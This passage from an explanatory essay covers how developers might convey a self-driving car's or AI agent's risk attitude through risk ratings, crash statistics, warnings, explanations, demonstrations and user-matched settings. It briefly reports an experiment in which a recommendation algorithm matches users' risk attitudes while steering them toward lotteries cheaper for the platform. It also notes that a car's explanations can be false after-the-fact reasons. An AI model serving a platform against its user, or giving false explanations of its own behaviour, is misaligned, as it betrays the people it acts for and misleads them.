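Drivers can take months to learn some of a car's habits, and a software update can change them overnight. The developer has measured many of these habits, or could, so it might tell people about them. It could put a risk rating on the settings screen, publish crash rates, have the car explain its manoeuvres, or show new owners a few recorded drives that reveal how much risk the car takes to save time.

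Researchers often assess such information by asking people afterwards how much they trust the system, which can be misleading. After a reassuring message, Ben, the imaginary passenger who expected the same 6-second gap from every car, might trust all the cars more but still expect 6 seconds from each. Good information might well make him trust the boldest car less. The important measure is whether people predict the system better, but surprisingly few experiments test this.

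### Risk ratings

Trading platforms such as eToro let people copy another investor's trades automatically, so their users delegate decisions about risk to someone they have never met. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, studied this kind of choice with 589 people in the UK, who picked among coin-toss gambles for real money. Three times during the session, an investor could either make the next choice herself or pay 10 pence or £1 to receive whatever gamble one of five earlier participants had picked. Freer and colleagues listed these five "experts" in a 2024 draft:

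| Expert | Quality rating | Risk rating | Past earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | £2.50 |
| B | High | Medium | £2.90 |
| C | Low | Medium | £4.60 |
| D | Low | High | £8.50 |
| E | High | High | £3.50 |

The quality rating reflects how much money an expert wasted through poor choices, such as taking a gamble that paid 55 or 15 when another paid 68 or 16. Past earnings are a poor guide to skill because they depended on coin tosses and on which of the expert's choices the software drew for payment.

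Every investor saw the experts' risk ratings. When the researchers hid the earnings, over 90% of the investors who delegated chose an expert with a high quality rating. When the researchers hid the quality ratings instead, over 90% chose one of the two highest earners, who were also the two worst decision-makers. When investors saw both, about half still chose those two, although the instructions had pointed out that the earnings often came from a different kind of task.

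The risk ratings had less influence. The share of investors who chose the low-risk expert was about twice as large when the earnings weren't shown, so a striking payoff may distract people from a risk rating beside it. But investors' own risk preferences did not correlate with the risk rating of the expert they chose, which suggests that cautious investors didn't use the ratings to find a cautious expert.

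A rating cannot help people who delegate for reasons unrelated to the expert. Nearly half the investors delegated even a choice between winning on heads and winning on tails, where nobody could improve their odds. Freer and colleagues attribute this to wanting to avoid the decision or to have someone else to blame. Saving effort was probably not the main reason, because the 200 people in a second experiment delegated only slightly less often, even though they had to do each task themselves before deciding whether to hand it over.

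The experts were human, so the percentages will probably differ for software. The distraction probably carries over, though, because an investing agent that took large risks in a good year will have a very high return to show next to its risk rating. The wish for someone to blame may carry over too. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a study in which people were punished less for a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine. Delegating to a person did not reduce their punishment as much. Freer and colleagues had to rate each expert's risk attitude from at most ten choices, but a rating of software could use more evidence.

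The wording of the label is a bigger problem. "Medium" in this experiment meant the middle third of 60 people. One menu contained four sensible gambles, which paid 34 or 33, 40 or 30, 68 or 16, and 88 or 6. An investor who reads "Medium" might expect either of the middle two, although one has a spread about five times as wide as the other. Professionals have similar trouble, according to a study by Stefan and others that Freer and colleagues cite. Finance professionals built portfolios for clients who had requested different levels of risk, and the portfolios overlapped considerably across levels.

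An evaluator could ask investors which gamble the person they followed would take, because knowing whom they followed doesn't show whether they could have predicted that choice. A car's label is more likely to pass this test if it states the behaviour itself, such as "turns across traffic when the gap is at least 5 seconds, or 7 in rain".

### Safety statistics

Crash statistics address a different error, a wrong idea of how likely the car is to hurt someone. In *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving, Policy Acceptance*, Andor (2024) and four co-investigators registered a large test of such information. They planned to survey about 3,000 households in Germany in the spring of 2024. Two groups of 1,000 would each receive different facts relevant to the risk of automated cars, and a third group of 1,000 would receive none. The registry entry includes no results, so it doesn't show whether the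 facts improved anyone's estimates.

The design is still useful because it measures "cognitive uncertainty", or how unsure people are of their own estimates. Two people might both guess that one trip in 100,000 ends in a serious crash, but one is confident her guess is within a factor of two, while the other thinks the rate could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million. The same reliable statistic should change the second person's estimate much more, and an average over both would hide the difference. The experiment also measures support for policies on automated cars, but this is a poor measure of whether the correction worked, because someone can learn the true crash rate and still reasonably oppose a policy.

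An immediate effect may not last. In the video experiment described in the previous section, claims about crash rates stopped making a significant difference to trust once people had watched a car drive. People also have evidence from the road itself. In *No Risk No Trust* (2019), participants judged the risk of nine driving scenarios from the type of traffic and from vehicles behaving abnormally. A driver who judges risk this way may remember a crash rate but not apply it to the junction she is approaching.

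Many people think they drive better than average, so they may accept that a robotaxi crashes less often than the average driver and still believe it crashes more often than they do. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers in recent cars would be harder to dismiss. People may also doubt the source of the data. Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026), in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, call Waymo's safety data one of the most extensive public views of self-driving safety, but caution that the company reports the data itself.

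An evaluator could test a statistic by asking people, a month after they read it, how many injury crashes they expect in the fleet's next 10 million miles. At Waymo's reported rate, the answer would be about 7, compared with 38 for human drivers. Someone who answers 7 has learned something about the car's safety but may still not know whether it will turn in front of the next van.

### Warnings and explanations during use

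People can also receive information while they are deciding whether to rely on the system. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested whether a constant display is enough. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road, and at each checkpoint they either looked for potholes in a photograph themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After the sixth checkpoint a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, while the participants' own accuracy stayed around 86%.

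An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. For 28 of the participants, that was the only help. The others also got a warning during the storm whenever they let the drone inspect for the second time within three checkpoints. The warning took a different form in each group. The storm figures below cover the last six checkpoints in the analysis:

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
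|---|---|---|---|
| None (indicator only) | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People who had only the indicator made no significant change, even though the storm was loud and the indicator had dropped. The written warning had the strongest effect, perhaps because it referred to the choice people had just made. The accuracy figures are roughly what the changes in behaviour should produce. Someone who inspects 63% of the photographs by hand should be right about 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% ≈ 73% of the time, and someone who inspects 22% by hand about 58%. Inspecting everything by hand would have raised accuracy to 86%, so even the best warning produced only about half of the possible improvement.

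The differences in accuracy between the groups weren't statistically significant, although the group with the written warning was significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than the group with no warning. The analysis also leaves out 78 of the 194 people who started, because they flew off course and failed to finish in time. The experiment still establishes fairly well that people can ignore accurate information that is always on the screen.

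It is less clear whether the warning improved anyone's understanding of the drone, because it more or less told people which button to press. Okamura and Yamada could have tested this by asking participants how often the drone would now be right, or by bringing back the good weather to see whether they started using the drone again. The software also needed information showing that the person would do better than the drone. A comparable warning about risk attitude would require a measure of how much risk the person accepts.

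An explanation may teach more than a warning if it helps the listener predict the next case. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) describes a comparison of several types of explanation for automated driving. "Why not" explanations, which say why the car didn't do something else, improved people's understanding the most. If a car waiting at a left turn displays "Waiting for a safe gap", its passenger learns nothing about how it judges gaps, because any car could display that. If it displays "Didn't turn: the gap was 5 seconds, and this car needs 6 in rain", she can predict what it will do with a 7-second gap in rain.

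The review also reports that people mostly agree on wanting explanations for near-crashes and emergencies, and want them less in ordinary driving. But near-crashes are rare, and passengers can learn much about a car's risk attitude from ordinary turns and merges. A car could explain its ordinary driving only to passengers who ask, or offer these explanations in the first few weeks. Training before driving can also help. In another study in the review, trained drivers took over faster in emergencies and had better-calibrated trust than untrained drivers.

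An explanation can also be false. If a car's neural network has no explicit threshold, a separate program may produce a plausible reason after the fact. A passenger who believes a false reason will feel informed but predict the car's behavior less accurately. The developer can check for this by comparing the stated reason with what the car does. If the explanation is that the car needs a 6-second gap in rain, the car should refuse nearly all shorter gaps in rain and accept most longer ones when nothing else is in the way.

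Many studies of displays in automated cars can't detect such a failure because of what they measure. Jansen, Colley and colleagues, for example, had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, with graphics marking what the car had detected and what it expected pedestrians to do. Their measures included perceived safety, trust and mental workload, and someone could score well on all three without knowing when the car would brake.

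Irlenbusch gives several cases in which transparency mainly changes how people feel. On a truck-sharing platform, a voice chatbot that revealed it was an AI at the start of a call got 11% fewer responses from drivers. Adding human-like fillers to its speech reduced this effect. Neither the disclosure nor the fillers helped drivers judge whether a job was worth taking. In a privacy study, clearer consent screens led people to share more data, and Irlenbusch asks whether they understood the consequences better or just felt reassured by the appearance of control.

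Explaining how a system works had mixed results in his survey. When people saw which words a program had used to classify film reviews, some trusted it less because its logic looked odd. Explaining how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' traits did not make people more willing to accept it. Evidence about performance worked better, as people learned to use forecasting algorithms more when they got feedback on how the algorithms performed relative to the alternatives. Irlenbusch concludes that transparency helps when it lets people tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones, or shows them when to object. By that standard, the film-review explanations might have succeeded if the odd logic made the program unreliable.

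The same caution applies to *Rise of the machines*, a 2022 article by Candrian and Scherer (it shares its title with the IIHS paper on Waymo's crashes). They found that people preferred delegating to AI over delegating to another person, especially when a decision could lead to losses. Making the decision process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This finding can't show whether transparency helped people understand the AI, because people who understand a system better may correctly decide to delegate no more than before, or even less.

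### Demonstrations that reveal what the car wants

A developer could also let people watch the car and choose what they watch. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, worked out how to choose. They assume that a viewer does something like inverse reinforcement learning, inferring the car's preferences from its behaviour, and they look for the drives that make this inference easiest. The method has five steps:

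1. Write the car's preferences as weights on features such as closeness to other cars, changes of speed and progress towards its goal.
2. List other sets of weights that a viewer might believe the car has.
3. Calculate how the car would drive under each set in many traffic situations.
4. Model how a viewer's belief in each set changes when she sees what the real car does.
5. Show the situation that most increases her belief in the true weights, then look for the best one to add.

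Step 4 uses Bayes's rule:

P(weights | examples) ∝ P(weights) × P(example 1 | weights) × P(example 2 | weights) × …

Take a car that has to move into the right-hand lane, where another car is approaching from behind. It can speed up and merge in front, or brake and merge behind, which costs 4 seconds. Merging in front would leave a gap of g seconds, and the car counts this closeness as a cost of w/g seconds. It therefore merges in front when w/g is less than 4, which means when the gap is longer than w/4. Suppose the viewer thinks that w might be 4, 8 or 16, with equal probability, and the true value is 8:

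| Gap if it merges in front | Bold car (w = 4) | Real car (w = 8) | Cautious car (w = 16) | Belief in the real weight after this example alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | In front | In front | In front | 33% |
| 3 seconds | In front | In front | Behind | 50% |
| 1.5 seconds | In front | Behind | Behind | 50% |

She would learn nothing from the first situation, however many times she watched it. The second rules out the cautious car and the third rules out the bold one, so a perfect reasoner would need just those two. Real viewers draw weaker conclusions. If a mismatch makes a set of weights a fifth as plausible instead of ruling it out, her belief in the correct weights after both examples is 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 71%, and another such pair would bring it to 93%.

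Most of the paper is about how real viewers differ from perfect ones. Huang and colleagues simulated 21,216 motorway situations with three lanes and one other car. A perfect viewer needed to see only one of them, because every other set of weights on the list would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried several models of a less exact viewer and used each to choose examples.

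They then ran the test that most of this research lacks. After watching the examples, 161 people looked at six new situations, chose which of four paths the car would take, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They gained that many points if they were right and lost that many if they were wrong. The best examples came from a model that assumes viewers still consider a set of weights possible if it produces a path close to the one they saw. People who saw these examples did significantly better than people who saw the one example meant for a perfect reasoner, but not significantly better than 28 others who had watched eight random situations.

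The likely reason, judging by the errors, is that people who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to think it always merged in front. They predicted merges behind less accurately than people who had seen no merging at all. A viewer who saw only the 3-second gap in the small example above might make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues then required the examples to include each of the car's strategies, and people who saw the new set did significantly better than the random group. Random examples that covered every strategy weren't enough. The total number of examples made almost no difference.

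The advantage over random examples is only just significant (p = 0.049), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. The damage from one-sided examples is better supported. People scored higher on the types of situation that the examples covered better (a correlation of 0.83), although the researchers devised this measure of coverage after seeing the errors. The finding is a good reason to distrust promotional videos, since a company that shows its car giving way ten times may leave viewers worse at predicting the car's behaviour than if they had seen nothing. In the journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (2019), Huang, Held and colleagues concluded that the original models didn't fully capture how people extrapolate, and proposed a stronger one.

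Later work adapted the examples to the learner. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, chose demonstrations based partly on what a viewer would wrongly expect the robot to do. Viewers got better at predicting behaviour that depended on the later lessons but worse at predicting behaviour covered in the early ones, perhaps because the lessons progressed too quickly.

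The same researchers therefore added tests. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a delivery robot that treats crossing mud as being as bad as taking three extra steps. The robot first makes a two-step detour round some mud, so the viewer can infer that crossing mud is at least as bad as two extra steps. Then it goes straight through mud where a detour would take four extra steps, so she can infer that crossing mud is no worse than four. The viewer then predicts the robot's route in a new place. If she gets it wrong, she sees the right answer and a simpler demonstration, and keeps taking tests until she gets one right.

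The analysis covered 204 people in three equal groups, and the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group. The researchers scored each prediction by its regret, which is how much worse the predicted route would be for the robot than its best route. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full course. The 43% reduction between demonstrations alone and the full course was statistically significant and came mostly from the harder of two tasks.

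People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who had asked only whether people felt they now understood would have concluded that the tests were useless. Developers who survey customers about a tutorial could easily make this mistake.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to improve the course by showing learners a common wrong prediction and asking them to explain and correct it. With only 39 participants, she found no significant benefit, either immediately or a day later. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about trade-offs, such as crossing mud versus taking extra steps. They generally predicted the robot better than people who copied earlier routes or restated the goal, though they may already have been better at the task. Still, this suggests that a tutorial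 should mention the trade-off as well as show the drives.

All these robots move through worlds where each action has a known result, so the demonstrations can teach trade-off weights but not risk attitude, which affects choices only when outcomes are uncertain. A car's developer would also have to vary the uncertainty, for example by showing the same turn with a clear view and then with a parked van hiding part of the road. The developer could run thousands of simulated turns and pick examples from just above and just below the gap at which the car's decision changes, without needing to know the weights inside a neural network.

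### Exploiting a car that people know is cautious

If a developer tells passengers how cautious its car is, everyone else can find out too. In 2018 the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that pedestrians may take advantage of automated cars because they can count on the cars to stop. Drivers could do the same by cutting in.

Suppose stepping into the road saves a pedestrian 10 seconds if the approaching car stops, and she considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds. She should then step out only if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 100,000. So she waits if human drivers would fail to stop once in 10,000 times, but crosses if she knows that an automated car would fail only once in a million. Each crossing is reasonable from her point of view, but a passenger whose car stops for 30 such people, at 8 seconds each, loses four minutes. The passenger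 may then choose a car that drives more boldly, or drive herself.

Some evidence supports the worry. In Perry and Ammari's study, one driver followed closely because other cars cut in, and Waymo blamed passive driving for disrupting traffic. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that pedestrians trust automated cars more at crossings with signals, apparently because they expect the cars always to obey the law. These observations suggest that people notice and use a car's caution, but they don't show how much more people would exploit it if a developer published the details.

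Disclosure may add little harm, because secrecy wouldn't last. Robotaxis are easy to recognise, and someone who walks past dozens of them a day will soon learn that they stop, perhaps before most passengers do. The developer can also choose what to publish. Crash rates and the car's behaviour in fog, for example, are of little use to someone who wants to cut in.

For some conflicts, a developer can publish the car's behaviour and still discourage other drivers from exploiting it. In a tie at a four-way stop, for example, another driver might gain 3 seconds by pushing in if the automated car gives way, and lose 10 if both set off and have to brake. If the car always gives way, he gains by pushing in. If it goes first 30% of the time, he loses 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9 seconds on average by pushing in, and knowing the percentage doesn't help him. The car would still have to brake when he goes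 anyway. Going first some of the time wouldn't be acceptable with a pedestrian in the road, where the car should always try to stop.

Pedestrians need accurate information for their own safety, too. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 17 metres to stop. It will hit someone who steps out 10 metres in front of it, however cautious its software is. Publishing stopping distances might discourage some of the people who now step out because they expect the car to stop.

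The people who exploit a car's caution are also in the most danger when a developer reduces it. A pedestrian who has learned to step out in front of robotaxis won't receive the update notes that passengers get in an app. If the developer makes the cars less cautious to stop her from delaying them, it will have to announce the change to the whole city.

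## Fitting the system's risk attitude to the user

Most attempts to close the gap between what people expect of a system and what it does aim to change the expectations. A developer can also change the system. People tend to expect a system to choose as they would, so an agent that copied its user's risk attitude would meet that expectation without the user having to learn anything. But the agent would have to find out what the user's attitude is, and in traffic other people would bear some of the risk.

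### A copy of the user or a standard tool

In a 2024 report for Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán describe two models of an agent that takes risks for someone else. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer fixes or lets vary only within limits, and the user can at most choose among the available tools.

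The proxy makes most sense when the agent acts in the user's name. An assistant that answers her emails and promises delivery dates she would have thought reckless misrepresents her, even if every parcel arrives on time. She may also care about the risks themselves and not just how they turn out. Suppose a cautious saver discovers that her adviser put her pension into a bet that could have wiped it out, and that the bet paid off. A proxy would not have made that bet. She has lost nothing if she was cautious only to protect her money, but if she minds anyone gambling with her pension, she has lost something despite the profit.

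The first argument for the tool is that some users are reckless, and a car shouldn't copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the limit. Copying can also serve a user badly when nobody else is at risk. Many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, and an agent that copied them would refuse it every time. Yet 100 such tosses bring in $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of an overall loss, compared with 50% for a single toss. An agent that makes hundreds of small decisions is in the same position as someone offered all 100 tosses, provided that the outcomes are independent and the user can afford a run of losses. A standard tool is also easier to test, because thousands of people use the same one and the developer can publish its record.

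An agent could partly match its user's attitude to risk, either by copying it within limits or by starting from a neutral attitude and moving only part of the way towards hers. It could also be more cautious with savings than with restaurant bookings.

Every agent needs a default risk attitude for users it knows nothing about. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the rear seatbelts broken would need her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule already assumes a good deal of risk aversion, because it treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than denying her the chance of a gain. A client whose adviser was too timid also has a legitimate complaint. The objection is convincing for investments but less so for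 cars, since a passenger can allow for a cautious car by leaving earlier but can't make up for a serious crash.

### Which evidence about a user to trust

Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool, partly because a person's risk attitude is so hard to measure. Lottery choices are convenient for testing language models, but people's answers to imaginary lotteries are a poor guide to what they do. The economists Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real payoffs than with imaginary ones, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the payoffs were real. Different methods even rank the same people differently, so Ana may come out bolder than Ben on one questionnaire and more cautious than him on another.

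Cruder questions have done better. Dohmen and others asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks. The answers gave a fairly reliable picture of people's general tendencies, as did reports of traffic offences and smoking, and they helped predict choices in experiments with real payoffs. But attitudes to risk in different areas, such as driving, health and money, had correlations of only around 0.5, so one explains about a quarter of the variation in another. An agent that has managed someone's investments for years may still have little evidence of how early she likes to be at the airport.

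Records of real behaviour are good evidence when they come from the same kind of decision, but a record of someone's trades doesn't show which alternatives she considered. An agent that assumes she looked at every share on the market will treat the shares she never considered as ones she rejected, and infer preferences from that.

The report proposes starting with a question such as "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?" and sorting users into five broad classes. For an international flight, someone who answered 0 or 1 would get to the airport six hours early, someone in the middle three hours early, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. The agent would then adjust to the user's behavior in each area separately, so a habit of booking late taxis wouldn't affect how it manages her pension. This is a sensible way to avoid inferring too much from little evidence, though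 nobody has yet shown that users would be happier with the result.

### Past choices against written instructions

An agent could learn about its user by watching her choose or by letting her explain what she wants. Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the lottery experiment with Claude Opus 4.5. In early 2026, 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 similar new choices, which the researchers used to score two agents, one that had seen only the earlier choices and one that had seen only the instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine a participant's bonus, so people had good reason to write clearly.

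| What the agent had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easiest choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

A person's past choices helped an agent predict her new ones slightly better than her instructions did. Out of 13 new choices, an agent that knew nothing about her got about 8.5 right, an agent with her instructions got 9.2, and an agent with her past choices got 9.6. A standard utility formula fitted to the same past choices got 75% right, about as well as the agent that had seen them. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the more revealing questions, so an agent wouldn't need to give its user a long test.

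The instructions seem to have fallen short because people found it hard to describe what they wanted. When an AI wrote the description from the same 13 choices, the agent that read it did almost as well as the one that saw the choices. The AI's descriptions were over six times as long as people's and used "expected" and "value" far more often, while people preferred "highest" and "chance".

Instructions worked worst for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. Someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice only divides both chances by four, so she wouldn't switch if she were maximising expected utility. She may be comfortable with both choices and still not know how to write them down as a rule.

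Results varied widely around the averages. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

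An operator who supplies both kinds of information should also know which one the model will follow. When the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

These results don't contradict the warning about lotteries. Participants played for real money, and the agents only had to predict their choices in more lotteries of the same kind in the same session. The experiment doesn't show that 13 lottery choices would help an agent book flights or set a car's following distance.

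### Letting people pick the algorithm

People may not want an agent to copy them, even if it could do so well. Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a co-author offered people two kinds of algorithm that would choose lotteries for them. One maximised the average payoff. The other used "modern decision science" to predict a person's choice from her previous ones, while avoiding clearly bad options. Most people delegated to the first algorithm from the start, and clearly fewer delegated to the second. People generally kept to their decision from round to round, but after winning nothing they were more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated them. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason for the difference in delegation.

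This is a problem for the proxy model. People may delegate a decision because they hope for better judgement than their own, and an algorithm that imitates them would offer little of that. The descriptions may also have influenced their choices, since "maximises the average payoff" specifies exactly what the algorithm will do, while "modern decision science" is vague. An experiment that described the imitating algorithm just as precisely could separate the two explanations. Either way, the popular choice may not suit cautious people, because an algorithm that maximises the average payoff will take gambles they would have turned down.

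A menu of tools has a different weakness, since users have to be able to judge the tools. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 people in the United States. He first measured their risk attitudes by asking what guaranteed amount they would accept instead of a coin toss for $10 or nothing. They then completed ten rounds with each of two algorithms, choosing each time from a ranked list of ten lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much the person should like them, given their risk attitude. The other also took into account what each lottery would cost the platform offering it.

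Suppose a cautious person likes two lotteries equally, a safe one that pays $4.50 on average and a risky one that pays $5.50. The first algorithm has no reason to rank either one higher. The second ranks the safe lottery first because it costs the platform a dollar less on average. An algorithm can therefore match its user's risk attitude while using her caution to make money for the platform instead of working for her.

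In the experiment, people with the platform's algorithm ended up with lotteries worth 57 cents less to them per round, judged by their own risk attitudes. They did notice something, since they took the top recommendation only 21% of the time, against 45% with the other algorithm. Schleef then gave them a dollar, which they could spend on raising the chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten more rounds, at two cents per percentage point. On average they spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm, enough to raise its chance from 50% to 57%. The amount people paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the better algorithm.

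Schleef concludes that people don't reliably recognize an algorithm that is aligned with them or judge how much it is worth. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, at two cents a point, the better algorithm didn't earn anyone enough extra money to cover its price. People who cared only about their earnings would all have paid nothing, however much they gained from it, so the lack of a relation between gain and payment doesn't show that they misjudged the gain. A lower price would have made a fairer test. The algorithms were also called only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", so people had to judge them from 20 rounds of experience. They could see the whole list of options each time, though, whereas someone who delegates completely sees only what the agent chose.

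### Knobs and named settings

Paté-Cornell imagines fitting an automated car to its passenger with a dashboard knob that sets how risk-averse the car should be. But she notes that this might raise liability issues if the car crashed while the knob was set to a high tolerance for risk.

The knob would leave a record of the setting the passenger chose. The manufacturer could reasonably argue in court that she had chosen the danger, and she could reasonably reply that it should never have sold a car with such a setting. Fear of being blamed for their choice might also lead people to choose a more cautious setting than they want, and the car would then not match their own risk attitude.

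It would be unfair to hold someone responsible for a setting she didn't understand. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night. Uber had disabled one automatic braking system, and its replacement waited a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms and give the human driver time to take over. That delay was a decision about risk, because it reduced needless stops but meant later braking in a real emergency. At about 39 miles per hour, the car would travel about 17 metres in a second.

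The safety driver says she believed the original system was on. The car warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact. Federal investigators named her distraction by a phone as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only her. She bore legal responsibility for a risk attitude that she hadn't chosen and, by her own account, didn't know about.

A name on a settings screen doesn't do much to prevent this. Drivers who tried Tesla's "Assertive" and "Mad Max" modes had to learn what they did by trial and error. Names of this kind can work when figures come with them. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to a table in which the broker Charles Schwab compared three model portfolios, using hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

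| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Average return per year | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Largest loss | 14% | 32% | 44% |

A saver can see from this that moving from "Moderate" to "Aggressive" would have added 0.6 percentage points a year to her return and made her worst loss 12 points deeper. American rules require workplace pension plans to provide similar comparisons, showing returns over one, five and ten years beside a market benchmark. For an AI travel agent, the report suggests listing the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. A table for a car could show the minutes saved per trip and the close calls per 1,000 miles in each mode.

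The agent can also check the setting later. If its user misses a connection, it could tell her there had been a 20% chance of this and ask whether she still wants it to take such chances. That is a better question than whether she was satisfied, because almost nobody is satisfied after missing a flight, even if the gamble was a good one for them.

### Why a car can't simply follow its passenger

A saver who picks an aggressive portfolio risks mostly her own money, but a passenger who picks an aggressive driving mode also puts cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers at risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) applies the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's work to automated driving. Hansson distinguishes between the people who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. He asks, among other things, whether the people exposed share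 in the benefit, whether they have any say, and whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure.

A saver who chooses how much risk to take also receives the gains and bears the losses. When a passenger can set how much risk a car takes, the passenger decides and saves the time, but a pedestrian at the kerb shares the danger without gaining anything or knowing the setting.

Thoma calls the choice of whose risk attitude to follow the moral proxy problem. The two route planners illustrated it, since caution can suit a single traveller while the gamble causes less delay over a whole fleet's trips. Thoma thinks that if a self-driving car stands in for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of cars, risk neutrality is the only reasonable policy, because it almost certainly leads to better results overall.

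However, the total number of expected deaths doesn't show how a risk is spread across people. A one-in-ten chance of death for one person and a one-in-a-million chance for each of 100,000 people both come to 0.1 expected deaths. *Away from Trolley Problems* suggests giving a person's life much more weight as their death becomes more likely, which would make the first case far worse. A regulator who accepted this would no longer simply minimise expected deaths.

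There are arguments for matching a system's risk attitude to its user's. People reasonably disagree about risk, and perhaps a company or government shouldn't impose one view on all of them. It would also be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they couldn't control and that make sense only for a whole fleet of cars. So if the law holds the driver responsible, there is some reason to make the car drive as she would.

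Thoma has a good reply to the complaint that compulsory settings are paternalistic. Imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately hers to make. A traveller can decide for herself how long to wait at the airport, but how close her car passes a cyclist is not only her business.

Passengers may also want limits on each other. Thoma cites Gogoll and Müller, who point out that people who can choose their own cars' ethics may all choose selfishly and all end up worse off. If a pushy driving setting saves its passenger two minutes a trip but delays everyone else by a total of five minutes, each passenger gains by switching it on, whatever the others do. But if everyone does, each saves two minutes and loses about five. They would all be better off with a rule against the setting, and could agree to one without giving up any of their preferences.

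### How people want traffic risk shared

If the passenger can't decide alone, a developer might ask what the public wants. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and let them move the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision.

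An invented example shows what was at stake. The car, with one passenger, is between a minibus carrying five people and a car carrying one:

| Per billion such situations | In the middle | Closer to the other car |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the minibus | 10 | 5 |
| Collisions with the other car | 10 | 20 |
| Deaths of the passenger | 20 | 25 |
| Deaths in total | 80 | 70 |

Moving over causes more collisions but fewer deaths, and the passenger pays for it with a higher risk to herself.

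On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. The study estimated that going from one person on each side to five against one shifted the car by about nine of the 99 steps. When participants had to imagine that they were in the car themselves, the shift was about eight steps, which is not significantly different. They seem to have known that leaving the middle made them less safe, since 50 of 57 people in a follow-up correctly picked it as the position where they would be safest.

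This willingness is surprising, because earlier research on unavoidable crashes had found a "social dilemma", in which people approve of cars that minimise total deaths but would rather ride in one that protects them at all costs. People may find it easier to accept a slightly higher chance of dying than certain death.

Krügel and Uhl also measured participants' own risk attitudes by asking what they would pay for a coin toss worth €100 or nothing. The average was under €13, which is very cautious for a gamble worth €50 on average. But people who would pay more for the toss didn't position the car differently from those who would pay less. This is a problem for designing a car to copy its passenger, because her attitude to gambling with her own money may be a poor guide to how she wants the car to treat other people. The measure was crude, though, and each participant positioned the car only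 once.

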